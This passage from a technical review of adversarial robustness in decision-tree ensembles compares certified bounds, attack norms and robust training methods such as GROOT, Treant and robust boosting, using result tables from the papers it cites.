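| Partitioned for b = 5 | 86% | 83% | 77% |

The ordinary forest ranks first without an attack and last after one feature is changed, when it scores below a classifier that always gives the same answer. The forest partitioned for b = 5 goes from last to first. Tree size probably explains some of this, because the ordinary forest's trees could grow without limit and the partitioned ones had at most eight leaves. In the 2021 version by Calzavara and colleagues, with 300 trees of at most 8 or 4 leaves, ordinary forests scored 77% after one change and 45% after two. The partitioned forests still did better, at 84% and 78%.

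To certify an example, the method assumes that changing a feature flips every correct tree that tests this feature on the example's path. It keeps separate lists for raising and lowering the feature, since the attacker can't do both. Suppose a forest has 33 trees, built from three random splits into 11 groups, and 25 of them classify an example correctly. The attacker needs 17 wrong votes and already has 8, so he must flip 9 trees. If each feature lies on the paths of at most three correct trees, three changed features might flip 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and the fast bound, which adds these counts, can't rule out an attack. But it counts a tree twice if the tree tests two of the three features. If every choice of three features involves such an overlap, no choice can flip more than 8 trees, and an exhaustive bound that counts distinct trees proves the example safe.

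The 2021 paper compares both bounds with the exact accuracy of forests of about 300 trees on breast-cancer data when an attacker changes three features.

| Forest partitioned for | Exact | Exhaustive bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 18.4% | 0% | 0% |
| b = 2 | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| b = 3 | 78.1% | 76.3% | 73.7% |
| b = 4 | 79.8% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| b = 5 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 80.7% |

The bounds are within five points of the true accuracy under attack when the forest's design value b is at least the attacker's budget, and useless when b is smaller. With b = 2, three changed features can affect three of the five groups in every split, and therefore a majority of the trees. The certificate counts all of those trees as flipped, although most of the examples survive. As a result, the gap between the forests for b = 2 and b = 3 is 76 points in certified accuracy, but 13 points in true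 accuracy.

Certified accuracy can reverse the ranking given by exact accuracy. With one changed feature, the forest partitioned for b = 1 has an exact accuracy of 91.2% and the forest for b = 5 has 89.5%, whereas both bounds give 88.6% for the first and 89.5% for the second. These differences amount to one or two examples in a test set of about 114, but in general certified accuracy favors models that fit the certificate's assumptions, just as accuracy under attack favors models that the attack searches poorly.

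The quick bounds are also useful for filtering examples before running an exact method. With three changed features, brute force takes about an hour per example. The fast bound takes 3.3 milliseconds and settles 80% of the examples, the exhaustive bound settles another 2%, and brute force handles the remaining 18%, which brings the average down to 36 seconds. The attacker can probably cause a misclassification on most of that 18%. No certificate can settle those examples, but running a good attack before brute force could settle many of them quickly.

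## Experiments that change the norm

Suppose two classifiers both get a test example right. Model P is a single stump, and the example's value lies 0.3 from its threshold. Model Q is a majority vote of five stumps on five different features, and each of the five values lies 0.1 from its threshold. An attacker can fool P by moving one feature by 0.3, but must move three features by 0.1 each to fool Q, because three of the five votes have to flip.

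| Norm | Distance for P | Distance for Q | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 3 | Q |
| L1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | tie |
| L2 | 0.3 | 0.173 | P |
| L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.1 | P |

If every test example had these distances, P would score 100% and Q 0% against an L2 attacker with a budget of 0.2. The ranking would reverse against an attacker who can set any one feature to any value, with Q scoring 100% and P 0%.

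If an attacker moves k features by m each, the perturbation has size m in L-infinity, m√k in L2 and mk in L1. A model that spreads its decision over many features therefore gains most in L1 and nothing in L-infinity. If Q had 101 stumps instead of five, the attacker would have to flip 51 of them. Q's distance would rise to 0.71 in L2 and 5.1 in L1, exceeding P's in both, but would stay at 0.1 in L-infinity.

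Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in the others. At equal budgets, the L-infinity attacker is the strongest, so an example that survives any L-infinity attack also survives any L2 or L1 attack. The guarantee in the other direction is much weaker. With d features, surviving an L2 budget of ε guarantees safety in L-infinity only up to ε/√d, and surviving an L1 budget of ε only up to ε/d. For an image of 784 pixels, these limits are ε/28 and ε/784.

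Yes-or-no features are an exception, as Kantchelian and colleagues point out. If the attacker must keep every feature at 0 or 1, the L1 size of a change is the number of features changed, and the L2 size is the square root of that number. Models then rank the same under L0, L1 and L2 at matching budgets. L-infinity can't separate the models, because every possible change has size 1.

### Seven models on handwritten digits

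In 2016, the same authors compared seven classifiers in all four norms. Each classifier had to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, using the brightness of 784 pixels as features. The models were boosted trees, a random forest, two linear models, a small neural network, a support vector machine that classifies an image by its similarity to stored training images, and a classifier that takes the largest of 30 linear scores for each class. The linear models misclassified 1.5% of the 1,990 test images. The other five misclassified 0.20% to 0.25%, a difference of one image.

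The distances came from 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly, so every robustness curve starts at 100%. Both tree ensembles ranked at the bottom in all four norms. Even the linear models were harder to fool, although their error on clean images was about six times that of the trees.

An exact solver computed the distances for the trees, the linear models and the maximum-of-linear-scores classifier. The distances for the neural network and the support vector machine came from attacks that may have missed smaller changes, so those two models may look more robust than they are. The experiment also covers only one easy pair of digits and ordinary training, so it can't show that trees are always the most fragile.

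### A model hardened in one norm

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, a fast greedy attack changed up to 28 pixels in every training image, by any amount, to worsen the current model's predictions as much as possible. They trained the next tree on the original and altered images, all correctly labeled. Training used more than 11 million altered images in total, and the final model's test error was 0.20%, slightly below the original model's 0.25%.

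In L0, the hardened model overtook the support vector machine, which had been the hardest to fool. In L1, L2 and L-infinity, it was easier to fool than the ordinary boosted trees. The losses are better established than the L0 gain because the solver didn't finish on the hardened model, so its distances are only upper bounds. The true losses can't be smaller than measured, but the L0 gain could partly reflect the incomplete search, which started from the kind of greedy attack the model had trained against.

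Chen and colleagues, in their paper on robust training, suggest that the early trees caused the problem. Boosting never revises a finished tree, so the later attack examples can affect only the later trees, and the vulnerable early ones stay in the sum. This might explain why the training failed to help in three norms. It does not explain why the model improved against the L0 attacker, who faces the same early trees, or why it became worse than ordinary boosted trees, which had no robust training. Unless the L0 gain is not real, something else must be involved.

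The contrast between P and Q suggests what that might be. An L0 attacker can move a pixel any distance, so he can cross a distant threshold as easily as one close to the data. Training against him penalizes reliance on any small group of pixels but doesn't reward keeping thresholds away from the data. The result could be a model like Q, which depends on many pixels with a small margin on each. That would fit the results in all four norms, but it remains a conjecture because the paper doesn't report the margins.

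The hardened model's trees also had a maximum depth of 6 instead of 4, which allows 63 tests per tree instead of 15, and its learning rate was half as large, so each tree contributed half as much to the sum. More thresholds could put some of them closer to any given image. But greater depth doesn't necessarily make a model easier to fool. Chen and colleagues used their own robust method to train 1,000 trees of depth 6 on the same digits, and these were harder to fool than ordinary trees of depth 4 in the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The cleanest control would be an ordinary model with the hardened model's depth and learning rate.

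### Gains beyond L-infinity

Chen and colleagues' method chooses each split for its performance under L-infinity changes. They used the exact solver to measure the effect in other norms. The table gives the average distance for the robust boosted trees divided by the average for ordinary ones.

| Dataset | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.02 | 1.72 | 1.49 |
| Cod-rna | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
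| Diabetes | 2.42 | 2.29 | 1.85 |
| Ijcnn1 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 4.92 | 4.29 | 2.56 |

Training for L-infinity helped in all three norms, but on every dataset the gain was largest in L-infinity, smaller in L2 and smallest in L1. On breast cancer and diabetes, an L1 gain was guaranteed because the robust model's average L-infinity distance exceeds the ordinary model's average L1 distance, and an example's L1 distance is never smaller than its L-infinity distance. On breast cancer, those averages are 0.406 and 0.328. The L1 gain was not guaranteed on the other three datasets, so those results are more informative.

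On cod-rna, the L1 gain is too small to make up for the lost accuracy. These averages cover only correctly classified examples, and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%. Counting each misclassified example as zero gives both models a mean L1 distance of about 0.057. With the same counting, the robust model still leads in L2, with a mean distance of about 0.055 versus 0.045.

The paper does not measure L0 distances for these models, but we can infer something about L0 from its results for single trees. On ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, the robustly trained tree has an average distance of 0.358 in L-infinity, L2 and L1. The three distances for an example can be equal only if one of the smallest attacks changes a single feature. Changing one feature is therefore enough to fool this tree on practically every example, and one is the lowest possible L0 distance for a correct prediction.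 Like P, the tree has a wide margin on one feature and no protection if the attacker can change that feature freely. The ordinary tree's distances are much shorter, at 0.096 in L-infinity and 0.127 in L1.

L-infinity training can also increase the L1 and L2 distances needed to evade a model, but with a large loss of accuracy. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* applied Chen and colleagues' method to a Twitter spam-link detector.

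| Training budget (L-infinity) | Mean L1 distance | Mean L2 distance | Clean accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.006 | 99.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.03 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 96.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.053 | 94.5% | 7.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.079 | 0.062 | 91.9% | 12.0% |

The L1 distance rises elevenfold between the first and last rows, but the false-alarm rate rises thirteenfold. Some of the difference between the ordinary detector and the robust ones may come from model size, since the ordinary detector had 30 trees of depth up to 8 and the robust ones had 150 trees of depth up to 24.

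### How the norm affects verification

Research on trees has concentrated on L-infinity partly because robustness is easier to compute in that norm. *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how hard exact verification is in each norm. The table combines its results with those for large-spread ensembles from the 2023 and 2024 papers by Calzavara and colleagues. "Fast" means verification time grows only polynomially with model size.

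| Model | L0 | L1 and L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Boosted stumps | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| Large-spread forest with majority vote | fast | fast | fast |
| Large-spread boosted trees | NP-hard | NP-hard | fast |
| Tree ensembles in general | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For boosted stumps, the L0 attack is simple because each feature contributes separately to the score. The algorithm finds the largest drop in the score that changing each feature can cause. If the attacker can change b features, it subtracts the b largest drops from the score. If the resulting score still gives the correct class, no attack with that budget exists.

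This method fails on deeper trees because reaching a damaging leaf may require changing several features at once. Suppose an attacker can change four features. One tree loses 5 points if he changes three specific features, and two other trees each lose 3 points if he changes two specific features. Attacking the tree with the best return per feature yields 5 points and leaves one change unused, while attacking the other two yields 6. Finding the best combination is the knapsack problem again, and Calzavara and colleagues build hard cases from trees of this kind in their 2024 proof.

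In L1, the shared budget also makes it unreliable to check stumps in pairs. With a budget of 0.2, the attacker can flip any two of Q's five stumps but never three, so pairwise checks would suggest a successful attack where none exists. Wang and colleagues therefore add a step to the grouped certificate described earlier. After finding a set of leaves whose boxes overlap, the certificate measures the distance from the example to their common region and discards the set if that distance exceeds the budget.

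### Training for L1 instead of L-infinity

Wang and colleagues also developed a training method for norms such as L1 and L2. It adds stumps one at a time, choosing each to minimize the loss under an estimate of the worst attack on the whole ensemble. It estimates this attack by filling in a table like the one described earlier for large-spread boosted trees, but feature by feature instead of tree by tree. It also rounds so that the estimate never understates the attack. On five L-infinity-trained ensembles, the L1 error estimated this way was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact value, and computing it was 40 to 120 times faster than using the exact solver.

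For deeper trees, the method tracks how much of the attacker's budget is left for each training example as it moves down the tree. An L1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 who pushes an example across a threshold 0.2 away has 0.3 left for the tests below.

The paper compares boosted stumps trained for L-infinity with ones trained for L1, and tests each under both norms. The table gives accuracy, converted from the paper's exact error rates. The numbers after each dataset are the L-infinity and L1 budgets used in both training and testing.

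| Dataset and budgets | Clean, L-infinity-trained | Clean, L1-trained | L-infinity attack, L-infinity-trained | L-infinity attack, L1-trained | L1 attack, L-infinity-trained | L1 attack, L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3, 1.0) | 95.6% | 98.5% | 89.1% | 82.5% | 0.7% | 64.2% |
| Shoe images (0.2, 0.5) | 90.8% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 72.4% | 43.0% | 67.8% |
| Digits 1 and 5 (0.3, 1.0) | 98.7% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 88.4% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
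| Digits 2 and 6 (0.3, 1.0) | 96.1% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 55.8% | 66.5% |

On all four datasets, the L-infinity-trained model is the most accurate of the three under the L-infinity attack, and the L1-trained model is the most accurate under the L1 attack, though its lead on digits 1 and 5 is narrow. Ordinary boosted stumps have the highest clean accuracy on every dataset, from 95.0% to 99.4%.

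The breast-cancer row also shows that the choice of norm and budget can matter a lot. Always predicting the more common class would score 74.5% on that test set. Both robust models beat that score under the L-infinity attack, but neither does under the L1 attack, where the L-infinity-trained model does slightly worse than ordinary stumps, which score 4.4%. This is compatible with the longer L1 distances that Chen and colleagues found on the same dataset. Their robust trees had an average L1 distance of 0.488, so a budget of 1.0 would be far more than a typical example could withstand.

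Wang and colleagues also compared the models using the same numerical budget in both norms, and the reversal largely disappeared. At equal budgets, training against the stronger L-infinity attacker also protects against the L1 attacker. On three image tasks, the L1-trained and L-infinity-trained models were within 1.4 percentage points of each other under both attacks. On the diabetes dataset, the L1-trained model led by about 3 points, or 5 of 154 records, under both attacks.

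The smallest gaps deserve little weight. For the L-infinity-trained model on digits 2 and 6, the paper's figures imply an accuracy of 90.4% under L1 attack and 91.4% under L-infinity attack, both at a budget of 0.3. On the same test set, accuracy can't be higher under the L-infinity attack, because at equal budgets that attacker can make every change the L1 attacker can. The larger reversals in the table are much bigger than this discrepancy. They occur at budgets where each attacker can make changes the other can't. For example, an L1 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker move one feature across its whole range, while an L-infinity budget of 0.3 lets the attacker move every feature by up to 0.3.

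The method also extends to deeper trees, but the results are less convincing. Small ensembles of five trees trained for L1 beat those trained for L-infinity under L1 attack on all four datasets. But on breast cancer and the shoes, the L1-trained ensembles scored only 53.0% and 34.8%, less than a constant answer would. Ensembles trained for L2 had certified accuracies between 6% and 49%, also below a constant answer on every dataset. Small training sets may be part of the problem, since L1 training of trees used only 5,000 images and L2 training only 1,000, to save time.

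### When one feature is enough

The paper also tests its stumps trained for the L-infinity norm against an attacker who can set any one feature to any value. Each ensemble has 20 stumps. The last column gives the average number of features an attacker can change, whichever ones they pick, without altering the prediction.

| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Under L-infinity attack | After one feature changes | Features tolerated |
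|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 89.1% | 4.4% | 0.04 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 64.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Shoe images, 0.1 | 88.7% | 83.7% | 2.09 |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 95.9% | 95.5% | 3.33 |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 91.4% | 73.6% | 1.22 |

The number of available features probably explains much of the difference. The breast-cancer data has 10 features and the diabetes data has 8, so a single feature can determine much of the score. The images have 784, so 20 stumps can use different pixels. L-infinity training neither requires nor prevents this spread, so a good L-infinity score on data with few features is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can falsify one entry.

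For breast cancer, the L1 results also give a lower bound on the L1-trained model's accuracy in this test. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so an L1 attacker with a budget of 1.0 can set any single feature to any value. The L1-trained model has 64.2% accuracy against that attacker, so it must have at least 64.2% when only one feature changes, compared with 4.4% for the L-infinity-trained model. Under the L-infinity attack, the L-infinity-trained model ranks first, with 89.1% accuracy against 82.5% for the L1-trained model. The ranking reverses as it did for P and Q, here with two models trained on real data.

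### Recent tests in several norms

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to compare the same tree ensembles across several norms. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* observes that robustness research still focuses overwhelmingly on neural networks. Its experiments vary the attack, the dataset and the budget, but always limit the change to each feature separately. The 2024 tests by Calzavara and colleagues cover L0, L1 and L-infinity, but the large-spread condition depends on the attacker, so they are less suited to tracking one robust model across norms.

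For neural networks, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in all four norms, using the area-based score described earlier. A different model ranks first in each norm. The model that ranks first in L1 is third in L0 and L2 but outside the top eight in L-infinity. The model that ranks first in L-infinity is outside the top eight in the other three norms.

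## Comparisons of robust training methods at different budgets

An ordinary training algorithm builds a tree from the root down. At each node it tries many features and thresholds, scores how well each split separates the classes, and keeps the best one. The score ignores how close the examples lie to the threshold, so a threshold 0.001 away from a hundred payments can score higher than one that leaves a wide gap, even though an attacker could push all hundred payments across the closer threshold. Robust training changes the score so that such splits rank lower, and the budget it trains against determines how wide a gap it favors.

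### Scoring a split under attack

Chen and colleagues score each split by the worst value an attacker could give it. If S(j, t) is the ordinary score for splitting feature j at threshold t, robust training looks for

max over j and t of [ min over the permitted changes of S(j, t) ]

With an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker can choose which side of the split an example falls on only if its value of feature j is within ε of the threshold.

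The paper illustrates this with ten points in a plane. Ordinary training picks a horizontal split that classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to the line that the attacker can move any of them across it, which reduces accuracy under attack to 0. Robust training picks a vertical split, which keeps an accuracy of 0.7 whatever the attacker does.

There are 2ᵐ ways to place m ambiguous examples, and the algorithm would have to search them again at every candidate threshold. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four placements: no change, all ambiguous examples on the left, all on the right, and each switched to the opposite side. They use the worst of the four scores.

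This shortcut can miss the worst case. Suppose a node holds five honest and five fraudulent payments. Three honest ones are on the left and three fraudulent ones are on the right, all too far from the threshold for an attack to move them across. The other four are within reach of the threshold, with one honest and one fraudulent payment on each side.

| Placement | Left (honest, fraud) | Right (honest, fraud) | Correct |
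|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 8 |
| All to the left | 5, 2 | 0, 3 | 8 |
| All to the right | 3, 0 | 2, 5 | 8 |
| Sides swapped | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 8 |
| Honest to the right, fraud to the left | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 6 |

An attacker who sorts the ambiguous payments by class leaves only six payments correct, although the split looks immune because all four standard cases leave eight correct. In *TREANT*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues object to the four-case shortcut because the worst of the four cases is not an upper bound on the damage.

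Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, avoid the shortcut with an algorithm called GROOT, which uses Gini impurity. This is 0 when one side of a split holds a single class and 0.5 when it holds two classes equally. Impurity depends only on how many examples of each class land on each side, not on which ones. The sixteen placements in the example therefore produce only nine distinct outcomes, and GROOT finds the worst with a formula instead of a search. It would calculate an average impurity of 0.48, compared with 0.32 from the four cases. Boosted trees can't use the same formula because each of their training examples has its own weight.

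GROOT also tries more thresholds. For an example with a feature value of 3.3 and a budget of 0.2, it scores splits at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the attacker can move the example across any threshold between 3.1 and 3.5, and the unperturbed example changes sides at 3.3.

### Other robust training methods

Treant, the algorithm by Calzavara and colleagues, also adjusts the values in the leaves. For each ambiguous example, it counts the larger of the losses on the two sides of the split, and it picks the leaf values that minimize the total loss. Their worked example has seven training points with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and an attacker who can push the third point across the first threshold. Ordinary leaf values of −1 and 2 give a squared error of 2, which the attacker can raise to 5. Treant's values of −1.5 and 1.6 limit the error under attack to 3.7.

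Splitting the right-hand leaf next gives a better fit, but it also lets the attacker do more harm by leaving the third point where it was, and the error under attack rises to 3.75. Treant therefore adds constraints that stop later splits from allowing a more harmful attack, which brings the error down to 3. Solving these constrained problems is slow, and GROOT trained about a hundred times faster than Treant in Vos and Verwer's tests.

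The robust boosting method in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* considers the whole ensemble. Each new tree has to lower a bound on the ensemble's training loss under attack, the same tree-by-tree bound that serves as a certificate. In a classifier of handwritten 2s and 6s trained with a budget of 0.3, almost all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves a pixel across a threshold. Ordinary training puts thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change is enough to cross them.

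All of these methods are greedy. They choose one split at a time, so they can fail on data where no single split helps, for example when an example belongs to class 1 only if exactly one of two features is high. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* instead uses a solver to optimize the whole tree at once, minimizing the number of training examples that can reach any leaf with the wrong label. The solver proved its trees optimal mostly up to a depth of 2. On real data, greedy training did nearly as well, and GROOT's trees were usually within 5% of the optimum on the training set.

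The newer *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests*, by Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk, trains trees with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps ten populations of trees, each competing with a population of perturbed datasets. Trees that stay accurate on the perturbed data survive and recombine, as do perturbations that many trees misclassify. Every 40 generations, the best members of each population migrate to neighboring populations. The final forest takes one tree from each population and sets their voting weights by solving a game between the trees and the attacks.

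### Calibrating the budget to the dataset

Comparing robust training methods requires a budget to train against and a budget to test at. Gerlach and colleagues search for the test budget rather than setting it by hand, choosing the L-infinity budget at which an attacker turns about 10% of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions into errors. They keep this target low because large changes are easier to notice, and they cite detectors that catch up to 98% of attacks on tabular data.

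The search starts with a guess for ε. An exact solver finds which test examples an attacker with that budget can successfully attack, which gives the success rate. A Newton-type step then improves the guess, and the process repeats until the rate is close enough to 10%. The search stores the smallest successful change found so far for each example, so later rounds only need to recheck unresolved examples.

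The table gives the average budget over ten searches. The last three columns come from the later comparison of training methods and show how an ordinary forest performed at that budget.

| Dataset | Budget ± standard deviation | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 73% | 70% | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 97% | 86% | 11% |
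| Ionosphere | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 92% | 83% | 10% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 58% | 41% | 29% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 | 85% | 84% | 1% |
| IEEE-CIS card fraud | 0.000152 ± 0.000003 | 77% | 10% | 87% |

The largest budget is about 400 times the smallest. An ε of 0.05 for all six datasets would have been about right for wine but far too large for card fraud.

The budget also depends on the forest used to find it. On the larger or more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees reached the 10% target at a smaller ε, so ordinary training made deeper trees more fragile. The number of trees had little effect beyond a certain point. This suggests that calibration could use a tenth of the trees at full depth, which would cut solver time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000.

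If a study calibrates the attack budget so that an ordinary forest loses a tenth of its correct predictions, a forest with 97% clean accuracy still scores about 87% under attack. A robust model that gives up more than ten points of clean accuracy can't beat it at that budget, however well it would do at a larger one. Changes in ranking should therefore be rarer and smaller in such studies than in those whose budgets reduce ordinary trees' accuracy to near zero.

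### Eight methods on six datasets

Gerlach and colleagues then trained eight kinds of model and computed their exact accuracy under attack. Two were an ordinary random forest and ordinary boosted trees. Four were forests trained with GROOT, with Chen and colleagues' four-case rule, with Treant or on noisy data. The last two were boosted trees trained with the four-case rule or with robust boosting. An automatic search tuned each model for both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The table gives medians over seven runs, in percent, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack second. Dashes mark methods left out of the results on the larger datasets, mostly because they timed out.

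| Model | Wine | Ionosphere | German credit | Malware | Card fraud | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 97 / 86 | 92 / 83 | 73 / 70 | 58 / 41 | 77 / 10 | 85 / 84 |
| Ordinary boosting | 93 / 84 | 85 / 80 | 69 / 66 | 56 / 45 | 76 / 3 | 81 / 81 |
| GROOT forest | 97 / 86 | 94 / 92 | 70 / 69 | 59 / 58 | 77 / 76 | 85 / 84 |
| Four-case forest | 95 / 88 | 94 / 88 | 74 / 71 | 60 / 57 | 76 / 73 | 85 / 85 |
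| Noise-trained forest | 98 / 84 | 92 / 88 | 78 / 50 | – | – | – |
| Treant forest | 91 / 77 | 91 / 88 | 69 / 66 | – | – | – |
| Four-case boosting | 95 / 87 | 91 / 80 | 73 / 70 | 59 / 46 | 74 / 41 | 85 / 85 |
| Robust boosting | 94 / 83 | 92 / 90 | 73 / 72 | 60 / 60 | 78 / 78 | 85 / 85 |

The clearest reversal is on German credit, where the noise-trained forest has the highest clean accuracy, 78%, and the lowest accuracy under attack, 50%. With 200 applicants in the test set, the attacker turns about 56 correct decisions into errors. Random noise seldom moves an example in the most damaging direction, so it approximates an attacker poorly. On ionosphere, however, the noise-trained forest did beat the ordinary one under attack, 88% to 83%.

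On wine, the ordinary forest has a higher median accuracy than the four-case forest without an attack (97% against 95%) but a lower one under attack (86% against 88%). The test set is a fifth of the 178 wines, or about 36, so a two-point gap is less than one wine. This reversal is too small to be a good reason for choosing either model.

Accuracy under attack varies most on the fraud data, where it ranges from 3% to 78%. Clean accuracy ranges only from 74% to 78%. Both ranges cover six of the eight models, since the other two have no results. The ordinary forest is one point more accurate than the four-case forest without an attack, but 63 points less accurate under attack.

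On the other datasets, the model that ranks first or ties for first on clean data also ranks first under attack. Robust boosting leads on card fraud in both cases. On malware, it ties for first on clean data and leads alone under attack, and GROOT does the same on ionosphere. The ordinary forest has higher clean accuracy than ordinary boosting on all six datasets. Under attack, it stays ahead on every dataset except malware, where it scores 41% and ordinary boosting scores 45%.

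In Gerlach and colleagues' medians, four-case boosting beats ordinary boosting under attack on five datasets and ties on ionosphere, yet they write that it brought no improvement in robustness and that they don't know why. The gains are mostly small, and on card fraud it still trails robust boosting by 37 points. The weakness of the four-case rule may contribute to that, though the forests trained with the same rule do well.

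### Scores that a constant answer could match

The paper warns that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the majority class. Tuning for clean accuracy as well was meant to prevent this, but the paper suggests it may still have happened to ordinary boosting on card fraud, which it describes as less accurate but more robust than the forest. The medians don't support that description, since boosting is only one point lower than the forest on clean data and is also lower under attack, at 3% against 10%. But the results varied a lot between runs, so some of the boosted models may well have drifted toward always predicting the same class.

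Robust boosting's result on this dataset is equally suspect. Its accuracy is 78% with or without an attack. A constant classifier would get the same result if 78% of the transactions were legitimate, but so would a good model that relied only on well-separated features. The share of the majority class in the test set, or the number of frauds each model caught, would show which explanation is right.

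In the German credit data, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a model that labels every applicant a good risk would get about 70% accuracy under any attack. Only the four-case forest and robust boosting beat that, by one and two points, or two and four applicants. The evidence that the noise-trained forest collapses is solid, but the differences among the leading models are too small to rank them reliably on this dataset.

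### The forest that lost 87% instead of 10%

At the attack budget used for card fraud, an attacker should have turned about a tenth of the ordinary forest's correct predictions into errors, leaving its accuracy at about 69%. Its accuracy under attack was actually 10%, and Gerlach and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The forest in the comparison differed from the one used to set the budget because its settings came from a different search. But that search selected for accuracy under attack, so it should have produced a more robust forest. On malware, the calibrated budgets varied so much between searches (0.007 ± 0.005) that their average could easily be too large for a given forest, which may explain the 29% loss there. That explanation doesn't apply to card fraud, where the budgets from the ten searches agreed to within about 2%.

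Such close agreement suggests a different explanation. If an important feature takes the same few values in thousands of transactions, all of those transactions lie at the same distance from the nearest threshold. Accuracy under attack then drops abruptly as ε grows, and no budget gives the attacker a success rate of exactly 10%. In their calibration runs, Gerlach and colleagues also stop the search when two trial budgets differ by only about 0.000001. Near an abrupt drop, this rule would return the budget where the drop occurs, and a test at that budget could land on either side. The accuracy of ordinary boosting falls just as far, from 76% to 3%, which also suggests that the cause is in the data rather than a chance result in one forest.

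This remains a guess, but it could easily be checked by rerunning the ordinary forest at ε = 0.00014. If its score jumps back to around 70%, the robust models' enormous lead on this dataset depends on a difference in ε of about 0.00001, and the eight methods would score much more alike at a marginally smaller budget. Until someone does this, the fraud results are good evidence that a model with high clean accuracy can fail completely under attack, but weaker evidence of how much robust training usually helps at a mild budget.

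### The cost of checking

Computing the exact scores took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. Within each dataset, the slowest models took about a hundred times as long as the fastest. Boosted trees were the quickest to verify. Ordinary, GROOT and four-case forests took roughly ten times as long as ordinary boosting.

GROOT and four-case forests trained in a few seconds at most but took 10 to 100 times longer to verify. Robust boosting took about ten times longer to train than to verify. On card fraud, it needed 2,823 seconds of training, compared with 2.5 for GROOT. Treant took 2,905 seconds to train on ionosphere, which has 351 examples. The tuned models also differed in size, so these times don't isolate the effect of the training method.

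Verification time affects the ranking, because tuning a model for accuracy under attack requires verifying every candidate. To save time, Gerlach and colleagues verified the candidates only on the validation set, about a fifth of the data. Models that are quick to verify can still be tuned over more candidates within the same time limit.

### Earlier tests at larger budgets

Before 2025, most comparisons of training methods reported two points on each robustness curve, clean accuracy and accuracy at one budget. The fullest set of exact results is in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, which trained boosted trees of depth 4 in four ways. The table again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

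| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Trained on attacked examples | Four-case rule | Robust boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 100 / 73.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 73.4 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| Cod-rna, 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.1 / 75.2 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 99.9 / 9.3 | 98.7 / 91.0 | 99.7 / 97.1 | 99.8 / 98.7 |
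| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 97.7 / 84.9 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
| Shoe images, 0.1 | 98.3 / 0.2 | 94.5 / 85.9 | 96.9 / 86.8 | 96.4 / 92.0 |
| Signs: 100 limit or roadworks, 8/255 | 99.1 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 91.6 | 98.5 / 90.3 | 97.4 / 95.3 |
| Signs: 30 or 70 limit, 8/255 | 85.8 / 68.6 | 83.8 / 73.3 | 88.5 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 79.1 |

Robust boosting ranks first under attack on all eight datasets but never ranks first on clean data. The top-ranked model therefore changes under attack on every dataset, whereas it changed on only some of Gerlach and colleagues' datasets. The attacker's larger budgets probably explain much of the difference, since the ordinary trees' accuracy under attack drops below 50% on five of the eight datasets.

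On the first pair of traffic signs, two of the three robust methods score lower under attack than ordinary training. But with trees of depth 8, the ordinary model drops to 80.3% under attack, and the model trained on attacked examples overtakes it at 86.7%. A ranking of training methods at one depth may not hold at another, even at the same budget.

The attacker's rules can also change how the defenses rank. The four-case rule beats training on attacked examples on six of these eight datasets. But Calzavara and colleagues found that the four-case models were even more fragile than those trained on attacked examples when each permitted change to a feature used a set amount of the attacker's budget.

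### Two results at the same ε

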